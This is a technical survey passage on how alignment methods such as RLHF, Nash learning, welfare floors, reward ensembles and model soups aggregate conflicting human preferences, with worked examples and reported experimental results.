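A single impact vector summarizes the whole system. For each query, we take the difference between the two answers' features and multiply it by the probability that the system gives the first answer, minus one half. The average over all queries is the impact vector ψ, which measures how much more of each feature the system delivers than random answers would. Person n's welfare, compared with random answers, is

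Uₙ = θₙ · ψ,

where θₙ is the person's list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose one query can get a detailed or a brief answer, and another can get a joking or a serious one. Stakeholder 1 values detail at 0.9 and jokes at 0.3. Stakeholder 2 dislikes both, with weights of −0.3 on detail and −0.9 on jokes. If we add over the two queries instead of averaging, each entry of the impact vector can range from −0.5 to 0.5, so the possible vectors fill a square.

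| System | Impact (detail, jokes) | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1's ideal: detailed, joking | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Stakeholder 2's ideal: brief, serious | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lottery over the two ideals | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Merged objective: detailed, serious | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The merged objective uses the average weights, 0.3 for detail and −0.3 for jokes, and picks the point of the square that lies farthest in that direction. The same procedure applies with more features and queries, where the square becomes a solid with many flat faces. The lottery averages the two ideal points, which gives the center of the square, where both stakeholders do no better than with random answers. Each would give way on the query that matters less to them in exchange for getting their way on the other, but neither one's ideal policy includes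 that trade.

But the merged objective depends on honest reports. If Stakeholder 1 claims to value jokes at 1 instead of the true 0.3, the average weight on jokes rises to 0.05, and the system adopts Stakeholder 1's ideal. Stakeholder 1's welfare doubles to 0.6, and Stakeholder 2's falls to −0.6.

Like random dictatorship, voting on each query separately is strategyproof in this model, as long as an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Gibbard's theorem doesn't apply, because the model allows only preferences that are weighted sums of features.

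Neither voting nor the lottery accounts for how much people care. Suppose 99 people each gain 0.01 from one answer, and one person gains 10 from the other. The merged objective picks the second answer, for a total of 10. The lottery picks the first answer 99 percent of the time, for an expected total of 1.08, compared with 5.5 for a fair coin toss between the two answers. Majority voting and the median method always pick the first answer, for a total of 0.99.

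Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery's distortion, the ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare it delivers, has no upper limit. For any odds the designers fix in advance, there are preferences under which the lottery achieves an arbitrarily small share of the merged policy's gain. This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' limit of 1/k, because that limit applies to total reward, while Wojtowicz and colleagues count only the improvement over random answers, which can be zero or negative.

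### Replacing the lottery with one model

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same impact vector as the lottery and therefore give each person the same expected welfare as the lottery does. Designers then don't need a separate policy for each person. In the example, the single model would give the detailed answer half the time and the joking answer the other half. Each point inside the solid corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's parameters. The model can only approximate points on the surface, because reaching them would require infinitely large parameters.

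The model matches the lottery's expected welfare but not its pattern of outcomes. If the system draws one stakeholder for both queries, that person gets their way twice, whereas the single model often gives each stakeholder one win. The match in expected welfare depends on the model continuing to answer at random. If operators make it always give the more probable answer, the 99 people in the earlier example get their way every time instead of 99 percent of the time.

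This result makes merging before and merging after harder to distinguish. In the model, a system chooses between two answers exactly as if developers had trained it on a single reward with a KL penalty. Mildly optimizing some single reward therefore gives each stakeholder the same expected welfare as the lottery would. But that reward generally isn't the average of the stakeholders' rewards. In the example with detail and jokes, the single reward is the same for every answer.

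### Pooled labels and the random labeler

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled labels by ordinary RLHF has the same impact vector as a system that picks a labeler at random for each query and copies that person's choice. The impact vectors match because each depends only on the average, over queries, of the choice probabilities multiplied by the feature differences. At the best fit, this average is the same for the model's probabilities as for the observed shares of labels.

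The result rests on several assumptions:

- People's values are weighted sums of a fixed set of features.
- Each query is as common in use as it was in training.
- The deployed model answers with the fitted probabilities, without further optimization.

If, in addition, labelers always choose the answer they prefer and each provides the same share of labels on every query, RLHF has the same expected impact as random dictatorship.

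The assumption about further optimization is the least realistic. Kim and colleagues observe that when two answers are nearly tied, RLHF without a penalty gives the slightly more popular one every time. Suppose 51 percent of labelers prefer one answer, which makes the fitted reward difference 0.04. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the preferred one 51 percent of the time with β = 1, 60 percent with β = 0.1, and 98 percent with β = 0.01. RLHF therefore resembles choosing a labeler at random when developers optimize gently and a majority vote on each query when they optimize hard.

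Real labelers are also inconsistent, especially when they have only a slight preference. Someone who honestly picks their preferred answer 57 percent of the time can increase their influence by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the labeler when labels are noisy, so RLHF is strategyproof only in the limit where labelers are perfectly consistent.

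When there are more than two possible answers, pooled comparisons don't contain enough information for random dictatorship. In the running example, one stakeholder ranks the answers A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, so they disagree about every pair. Two people with the rankings C, A, B and B, A, C would also disagree about every pair. Random dictatorship would toss a coin between A and B for the first two people and between C and B for the others, but the pooled comparisons are identical. Kim and colleagues conclude that no method that learns only from such comparisons can implement random dictatorship. (With many candidate answers, standard reward learning instead ranks them much as a voting rule called the Borda count does.)

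### Tests on four sets of human choices

To find out how much the lottery loses in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's preferences from four sets of real choices and calculated each person's welfare under each rule.

| Choice | Participants | Welfare lost by the lottery | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | Respondents with about 400 choices each | 15.7% | 66 points |
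| Which language model answer is better | 2,387 annotators | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Who should receive donated food | 19 stakeholders in a food charity | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | Participants in the Moral Machine project | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is the share of the merged policy's improvement over random answers that the lottery fails to achieve. The majority margin is the average gap between the percentages of people on the two sides of a query. The lottery lost more where people were more evenly divided, but the losses were far below the theoretical worst case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features should count in someone's favor but disagreed about how much. In the other two datasets, they often also disagreed about the direction.

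The losses are also smaller than the average margins alone would suggest. If everyone cared equally about every query and every query had the average margin, the lottery would lose 34 percent on kidneys and 59 percent on trolley problems. It loses less because most of the achievable welfare comes from queries with large majorities, where a randomly chosen person usually agrees with the merged objective.

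These figures depend on estimates of how strongly people feel. The estimates are least reliable for the trolley problems, where they correctly predicted only 60 percent of the choices not used to fit them, compared with 88 percent for kidneys. Some of the apparent disagreement about trolley problems may therefore be noise, and the 41.8 percent loss is the least certain of the four.

In the language model data, the merged objective, RLHF and the lottery each left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. A random draw gives people with minority views a share of the decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that they benefit overall. Still, when choices were nearly deterministic, welfare varied less from person to person under the lottery than under the merged objective or RLHF in all four datasets. Designers who care about equality as well as total welfare might therefore accept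 part of the loss.

### Welfare floors

Designers can protect people more directly by maximizing the merged objective while guaranteeing each person a minimum level of welfare. Suppose Stakeholder 1 has a weight of 0.8 in the running example, so "always A" maximizes the merged objective and Stakeholder 2 gets nothing. If Stakeholder 2 must get at least 0.35, the best policy answers A half the time and C half the time, which gives Stakeholders 1 and 2 welfare of 0.85 and 0.35, respectively.

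Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. In this example, the same policy is optimal, though tied with others, when Stakeholder 1's weight is 0.7 and Stakeholder 2's is 0.3. Designers could also set each person's floor at the value that person would expect under random dictatorship. The system would then choose the policy with the highest total value among those that leave everyone at least as well off as random dictatorship would.

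On the language model data, floors eliminated the losses below the chosen level but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a few annotators with unusual preferences. Removing one of them made everyone else better off, so a floor can lower average welfare substantially even when few people need it.

Floors also give people a new reason to lie. If Stakeholder 2 claims that C is worth only 0.35 to them, the system has to answer C every time to meet the floor. Stakeholder 2 then actually gets 0.7, twice what they would get by reporting honestly. The guarantee that each person does at least as well as under the lottery therefore holds only for reported preferences.

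### Ensembles that match disagreement

A literal random dictatorship needs a policy for every person, but developers rarely have enough data from a single person to train that policy. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead learn a small set, or ensemble, of reward functions from pooled comparisons. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if it matches how people split on every pair of answers. For example, if 70 percent of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward functions with 70 percent of the total weight should score it higher.

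Developers then train one policy on each reward function. For each request, the system can pick a policy with probability equal to that policy's weight. It can also show answers from several policies or let users choose a policy.

Halpern and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared gap between the ensemble's split and the annotators' split. They prove that the number of reward functions needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of annotators. If we could pick 25 annotators at random and use their true rewards, the expected error would be at most 0.01, equivalent to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the exact splits are known. The practical method trains one reward model on the observed splits, trains the next on the remaining errors, and readjusts the weights after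 each addition.

Halpern and colleagues tested this method on four datasets, using ensembles of up to eight reward models built from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single reward function that picks a winner for every pair. The gains leveled off at around six models.

That benchmark is easy to beat because it treats every majority as unanimous. If annotators split 63 to 37 on a pair, its squared error is at least 0.37², or about 0.14. A standard reward model that predicts probabilities could do better, although a policy optimized hard against it would still produce the answers the majority prefers. One of the datasets also used scores from models instead of human annotators. The experiments tested the reward models without training a policy on each, so they don't show that the answers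 users receive would match the annotators' disagreements.

Even perfect pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee the right lottery. An ensemble that gives half its weight to the ranking C, A, B and half to B, A, C is perfectly calibrated for the running example. Drawing one of its two policies at random would produce C or B with equal probability. Stakeholder 1 would expect 0.35 and Stakeholder 2 would expect 0.85, even though the data are symmetric between them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching people's favorites among larger sets of answers would require richer data, such as full rankings. Unlike random dictatorship, the ensemble also doesn't guarantee honest reporting, because its weights depend on what people report.

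An ensemble lets developers leave out extreme views. Random dictatorship gives a person with dangerous aims the same chance of being picked as anyone else, and for some requests even one harmful answer in a thousand is too many. Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove reward functions that disagree with the population far more than necessary without losing much calibration. But the theorem offers little protection when people disagree a lot. Even in the dataset with the most agreement, any reward function must disagree with annotators at least 16 percent of the time, and the theorem would still allow up to a quarter of the weight to go to reward functions that disagree with them more than 80 percent of the time. Removing outliers also excludes people whose values are unusual but harmless, so designers who want to prevent dangerous answers should screen for danger directly.

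## What training on pooled feedback and group rewards merges

The case for merging first assumes that designers know each stakeholder's utilities and can add them up. Developers of language models rarely have this information, and they pool people's comparisons without first estimating each person's utilities. Pooling does merge people's choices before optimization, but it doesn't produce the weighted sum of utilities that Harsanyi's theorem supports.

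### The voting rule inside a reward model

Developers usually fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y a reward r(y) and assumes that people prefer y to z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards mean a 50–50 split, a difference of 1 means 73–27, and a difference of 3 means 95–5.

When people disagree, fitting this model amounts to holding an election by Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against opponents drawn at random from the candidate answers. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a free choice of reward for each answer. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) improves the match to the data, which requires that

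Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins, and the right side is the share the model predicts. Every answer faces the same pool of opponents, so the right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for each. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore always has a higher reward.

Suppose 60 percent of people share Stakeholder 1's values from the running example, 40 percent share Stakeholder 2's, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer:

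| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 40% | 40% | 0.4 |
| C | 40% | 60% | – | 50% | 0.7 |

C has the highest average worth, but A wins the Borda count. The fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, a policy trained on them answers A 93 percent of the time.

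The result also depends on which other answers people compared. Suppose the pool also contains D, worth 0.4 to everyone. Everyone prefers C to D, so C's Borda score rises to 67 percent while A's stays at 60, and C wins. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favor broadly acceptable answers over polarizing ones, and that critics think it favors bland ones. In this example, it favors the compromise, C, only when the pool includes an answer like D that everyone ranks below C.

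Near-duplicate answers also affect the result, as they did in voting by volume. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others in the pool, but designers then have to choose how to measure similarity.

Real reward models depart from the theorem in a more worrying way, because they compute every reward from one shared set of parameters and so can't adjust each answer's reward independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward that is linear in fixed features can violate even the Pareto principle, ranking answer B above answer A when every annotator prefers A. This happens because misranking that pair can improve the fit on comparisons that are more common or affect the training loss more.

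Many developers also replace the split on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. That turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote. A still comes first in the example, but the training data no longer record the 40 percent who disagree.

### Why comparisons hide strength of preference

If C were worth 0.4 to everyone instead of 0.7, each person would still rank A, B and C in the same order, so every percentage in the table would stay the same. But A would have the highest average worth. No method that uses only those percentages can pick the option with the highest average worth in both cases.

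Inconsistent choices provide more information than consistent ones about how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A over C 95 percent of the time prefers A more strongly than someone who picks it 55 percent of the time. With enough repeated choices, one could work out the gaps between a person's utilities. But developers lose this information when they pool a single choice from each of many people.

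Aouad and colleagues give an example with one proposed option and the status quo. The option is worth 1 more than the status quo to 70 percent of people and 3 less to the other 30 percent, so its average effect is −0.2. The first group picks it 73 percent of the time and the second 5 percent of the time. It therefore wins 53 percent of the pooled comparisons, and the fitted reward ranks it above the status quo. If the second group instead lost 10, the average effect would be −2.3, but the option would still win 51 percent. The larger loss changes the result so little because the second group already rejected the option 95 percent of the time and could at most reject it every time.

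Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for this bias, assuming that utilities are linear in an answer's features and that the feature differences are normally distributed. The fitted reward is then proportional to an average of people's values, with each person weighted by the average variance of their choices. Someone who is nearly certain about every comparison has almost no influence, because their choices have almost no variance.

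Their remedy, the sign estimator, changes the training loss so that the reward model learns to predict only which answer wins each comparison, not by how much. They prove that this recovers the population's average ranking if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average. In their own example, utilities aren't symmetric, and the sign estimator would also pick the harmful option because a majority prefers it. In a simulation with artificial personas based on real people, ordinary pooling ranked most pairs correctly, disagreeing with the true average preference on 12 percent of them, and the sign estimator reduced that to 8 percent.

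With only one comparison from each person, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. Developers could then optimize any welfare function they like, including one that favors equality. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

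### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can get. They assume that each person gives every answer x a utility u(x) between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how reliably choices follow utilities. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the KL weight.) They measure welfare by average utility and calculate each method's worst-case distortion ratio with unlimited data.

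If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

For example, suppose one person in five values a special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. With s = 5, the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the first group chooses it nearly every time and the second rejects it only slightly more often than not. The other answers also tie with one another, so the pooled comparisons don't identify the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

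For RLHF without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of this bound:

| s | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The losses grow as people become more consistent, because consistent choices carry less information about how strong their preferences are. For large s, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s, which is twice the lowest distortion any method can guarantee.

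A limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model makes RLHF's worst case much worse. Suppose s = 10 and 999 people in 1,000 value answer F at 0.1, G at 0 and H at 1. The remaining person values only G, at 1. Nearly all the comparisons in the data pair H with F or G. F wins 0.06 percent of its comparisons with H, and G wins 0.10 percent because of its one supporter, so G gets a higher reward than F. This doesn't matter if the system can answer H. But if the reference model almost never produces H, the trained policy is limited to F and G, and it answers G. The average utility is then 0.001, compared with about 0.1 for F.

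Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with s. Their construction requires a large mismatch between the answers people compared and those the reference model gives. They leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match, which is more relevant to developers who collect comparisons on their own model's outputs.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that skips the reward and directly uses the shares of people who prefer one answer to another. It treats training as a game between two policies that each produce an answer. A policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer minus the probability that they prefer the other's. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In practice, developers approach it by training a model against its own earlier versions.

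Without a KL penalty, the solution for a single prompt is what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. If one answer beats every other by majority, the lottery always picks that answer. It randomizes when majorities form a cycle, as they do for the three plans in the earlier example on normalization. Y beats X by 70 to 30, Z beats Y by 70 to 30, and X beats Z by 60 to 40. The maximal lottery picks X and Z 40 percent of the time each and Y 20 percent. Random dictatorship, which picks each plan in proportion to the share of people who rank it first, would pick Z 40 percent of the time and X and Y 30 percent each.

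Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. Because no policy beats the Nash policy, it wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. The curve σ is steepest at zero and flattens from there, so someone who values two answers at u and v prefers the first with a probability of at most

½ + s(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s.

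Averaging this over people and answers shows that the Nash policy's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best achievable. Its distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound. The same guarantee holds with a limit on KL divergence, if the policy is compared with the best one within that limit. It also holds regardless of which pairs people compared.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and Nash learning still doesn't account for how much people value a compromise. In the example with a 60–40 split, A beats both B and C by majority, so the Nash policy is "always A", the same as under strongly optimized RLHF. Nash learning can produce a lottery, but in this example it gives the 40 percent no share of the decisions.

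A good population average can also hide poor results for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group in a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their algorithm keeps a lottery over answers for each group and gives each user a weighted average of the lotteries for that user's groups. This averaging resembles merging after optimization, but the lotteries are not optimized separately, because the algorithm updates each one according to how well it does against the current average.

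They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured welfare with other people's ratings. For each of six groups, they divided the welfare from the best single lottery for that group by the welfare the group received, so a higher ratio is worse. The ratio for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when a coffee was picked at random. Nash learning, which learns one policy from the pooled comparisons, therefore left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did.

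In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas. The new algorithm scored 1.07, Nash learning 1.36 and random choice 1.74, where lower is better. Random choice did worst partly because two of the six explanations were wrong. The new algorithm's gains depend on giving different people different answers, which works for coffee and explanations but not when everyone has to live with the same outcome.

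### Merging a reward for each group

For shared outcomes, developers can keep a separate reward for each group and merge the rewards before training. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF, which trains the policy to maximize the lowest of the groups' expected rewards, regardless of group size.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, cover a whole family of rules between the average and the minimum. For two rewards with weights w and 1 − w, the combined score is

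(w r₁^p + (1 − w) r₂^p)^(1/p), with p at most 1.

At p = 1, the score is the weighted average. Lower values of p give more importance to whichever reward is lower, and as p goes to minus infinity, the score becomes the minimum.

Their method optimizes this merged objective by mixing policies that developers have already trained separately. Designers choose a target for the combined score. The system starts with a geometric mixture of the policies, estimates the expected reward on each objective from 100 samples, and shifts the mixture's weights in the direction that leads most directly to the target. It repeats the estimate and the shift seven times. Because it measures the mixture's own rewards, it can take into account how good a compromise is, which a formula that uses only the finished policies can't do when optimization has removed the compromise. The method applies the curved function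 ex ante, to expected rewards rather than to each answer's scores.

Xiong and Singh fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, one for each of three existing reward models that score harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. With p = 0.5, they measured how far each method's expected rewards fell from the target, so lower is better:

| Weights on harmlessness and helpfulness | Xiong and Singh's method | Weight averaging | Multi-objective decoding | Training on the merged reward |
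|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 1.46 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.31 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.53 |

The poor results in the last column probably reflect a technical problem rather than a weakness of merging rewards before training. The formula doesn't work for negative rewards, so Xiong and Singh replaced them with zero when training on the merged reward. Training then had no signal for how to improve answers with negative rewards, which they suggest caused the poor results. The two other baselines optimized a weighted average rather than the target used for scoring. With harmlessness and humor, the new method did about as well as multi-objective decoding for three of the five sets of weights and better for the other two.

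The comparison with MaxMin-RLHF is mixed. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the new method's two rewards was 0.034, against −0.135 for MaxMin-RLHF. On harmlessness and humor, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better, 1.146 to 1.097. Xiong and Singh also simulated two groups with different rules for combining the same objectives. In seven of ten cases, their method came closer to satisfying both groups than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF did. No groups of people took part, so these experiments test optimization methods more than ways of handling human disagreement.

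### Merging rules across countries

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used survey data from real populations. In its federated setup, each group keeps its data private and sends only rewards to a central server, which merges them and trains the model. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which contain 2,554 multiple-choice questions. A small model for each country predicted how people there would answer.

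The model being trained, a version of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters, predicted either the share of people choosing each option or the order of the options from most to least popular. It received a separate reward for each country, based on how well it matched that country's answers. The server then combined these rewards by taking the average, the lowest or the highest, or by using an adaptive rule that gave more weight to countries whose answers the model had matched poorly so far.

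To measure fairness, Srewa and colleagues calculated 1/(1 + v²) for each question and averaged the results, where v is the standard deviation of the countries' rewards divided by their mean. The index is 1 when every country gets the same reward. When the model had to rank the options and received credit for each option in the right position, weighted toward the top of the ranking, the results were:

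| Merging rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning on averaged preferences, without RLHF | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, which had the highest average score and fairness index here. Plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country. The paper's discussion reports the opposite because it quotes the adaptive rule's average score, 0.61, as its worst score. Taking the lowest reward should protect the worst-served country most, but it gave that country the lowest score of the four rules, possibly because using only one reward per question leaves less information for training.

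The differences were even smaller when the model predicted percentages. With a reward based on the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, all four rules had a fairness index of 0.98 or 0.99 on that measure. The adaptive rule also switches to plain averaging whenever the index reaches 0.9, so it may have been identical to plain averaging for much of training.

A model can have a high index and still serve people badly. In some runs the index was 1.00 even though the model got the full ranking right less than 30 percent of the time, because its accuracy was equally low for every country. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey data may make agreement between groups relatively easy. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which rule works best when groups want incompatible answers.

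### Ratings from the United States and Germany

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers merge the same human feedback in different ways. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts involving gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, using a five-point scale. Raters gave different scores to the same response about 85 percent of the time.

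The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They prepared the ratings in five ways and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the trained models' responses:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
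| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than taking a majority vote. The amount of training data may explain part of this, since each response had an average of about three ratings. Having less data almost certainly contributed to the poor result for unanimous ratings, because raters agreed on only about one response in seven. But averaging also leaves one rating per response, and it did about as well as keeping them all. This suggests the majority vote did worse mainly because it discards the minority's ratings.

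Information about intensity also helped. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two points and dropped neutral ratings, the improvement shrank from 0.242 to 0.198. In this study, how they merged the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084.

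However, lower toxicity isn't the same as higher welfare for the raters, who disagreed about which responses were toxic. A model could score well by following the most sensitive raters on every prompt. The study shows that discarding disagreement changes a model's behavior considerably, but it doesn't show that the raters would prefer the model trained on every rating.

### Whether the fault lies in pooling or in merging first

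The example with a 60–40 split separates the two explanations. If developers optimize hard, the methods give these results:

| Method | If C is worth 0.7 | If C is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF or Nash learning on pooled comparisons | Always A, average 0.60 | Always A, average 0.60 |
| Lottery over the two groups' policies | A 60%, B 40%, average 0.52 | A 60%, B 40%, average 0.52 |
| Training on everyone's average reward | Always C, average 0.70 | Always A, average 0.60 |
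| Maximizing the lower of the groups' expected rewards | Always C, average 0.70 | A 50%, B 50%, average 0.50 |

Neither pooled comparisons nor the lottery over finished policies responds to how much stakeholders value C. The methods that merge rewards do, and they also merge before optimization. The failures of pooled RLHF are therefore evidence against discarding information about how strong preferences are and who made each choice, not against merging before optimization.

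Merging later wouldn't recover that information. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound applies to any method that learns from one comparison per person, including one that ends in a lottery. A stakeholder who always picks the answer they prefer reveals only a ranking, even if developers train a separate policy on that person's choices. To find out whether C is a good compromise, developers need ratings on a common scale or repeated choices from the same people, with a record of who made which choice.

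## Experiments that merge fine-tuned language models

Researchers have compared merging rewards before training with merging separately trained language models. The two approaches did about equally well in early tests, but a method that merges rewards before training did better in the most thorough recent comparison. Nearly all these experiments merged objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness rather than the values of people who disagree.

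### Rewarded Soups

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) tested averaging the weights of several copies of the same model, each fine-tuned on a different reward. After training, developers can choose how much each copy contributes to the average, either by using the proportions a user asks for or by trying several averages on sample prompts.

One test used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. One reward model scored completeness and another factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues trained one model on each reward and averaged their parameters, then compared the results with models trained separately on different weightings of the two rewards. They measured the area between each method's trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news, averaging parameters scored 0.367 and training on merged rewards scored 0.340.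 On Reddit, averaging parameters scored slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Two training runs therefore gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as a separate run for every weighting.

Rame and colleagues also checked whether each averaged model earned at least the weighted average of the separate models' rewards, which is the expected reward from picking one of those models at random with the same weighting. The averaged models met this benchmark in summarization, image captioning and simulated walking. The results also held in summarization and captioning when the researchers trained the models for twice as long.

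Averaging worked better when the rewards were more compatible. In image generation, it beat training on merged rewards when both rewards measured visual appeal, but did worse when the researchers added a reward that was inversely correlated with image quality. Rame and colleagues expect less favorable results when rewards directly oppose each other, which is the case that matters most for stakeholders in serious conflict. They expect this partly because the models' parameters then end up further apart. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) similarly argues that when the separate models differ a lot, the merged one may do badly on every objective.

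*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method from 2023, Personalized Soups, which follows the same procedure with a user's own weights. It therefore merges one person's criteria at a time.

### The compromise that the proof assumes

Two finished policies don't reveal whether C is a good compromise, so it may seem surprising that averaging two finished models can find one. Rame and colleagues prove that it can, but their proof assumes a particular shape for the rewards. Write θ for a model's parameters and θᵢ for the parameters that maximize reward i. In the simplest version, each reward falls with the squared distance from its best parameters:

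Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²,

where ηᵢ determines how fast the reward falls. The proof also assumes that each training run finds its optimum. If reward i has weight μᵢ, setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero gives the best parameters for the merged reward:

θ = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ.

This is an average of the separate models' parameters, with each model weighted in proportion to μᵢηᵢ. Averaging two models equally therefore gives their rewards equal weight only if both rewards fall equally fast.

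Suppose each stakeholder's reward falls with the square of the distance from their best model, which is worth 1 to them and 0 to the other stakeholder. The model halfway between the two is half as far from each optimum, so each stakeholder loses a quarter as much and gets 0.75. The quadratic assumption therefore guarantees a good compromise halfway between any two such models, which rules out conflicts where every compromise is poor. It also fills in the information that separate optimization discards.

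Rame and colleagues relax the assumption for two rewards by letting each be more sensitive to some parameters than others. The loss depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' sensitivities to any one parameter. With equal weights and equal stakes, if M is 2, the loss in average reward is at most 3 percent of what each stakeholder would lose by getting the other's best model. If M is 10, it is at most 17 percent. A quadratic approximation is plausible when fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly.

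### Training the components on mixtures

Xie and colleagues illustrate the problem of unequal sensitivity with a model that has just two parameters, x and y. The rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Averaging these points gives (2, 0), but the average reward is highest at (2, −0.6) because the second reward is four times as sensitive to y as the first. At (2, 0), the average reward is 0.9 below its maximum. Putting 71 percent of the weight on the second model would reduce the shortfall to 0.26. No weight can eliminate it, because the same weight applies to both parameters.

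Their method, Bone Soup, trains each component on a mixture of the rewards before averaging the parameters. In the example, one component trains on 60 percent r₁ and 40 percent r₂, and the other on the reverse. Averaging them gives about (2, −0.58), where the shortfall is less than 0.001. Bone Soup combines rewards before optimization and parameters after it. The components already reflect both rewards, so parameter averaging only has to cover the small distance between them.

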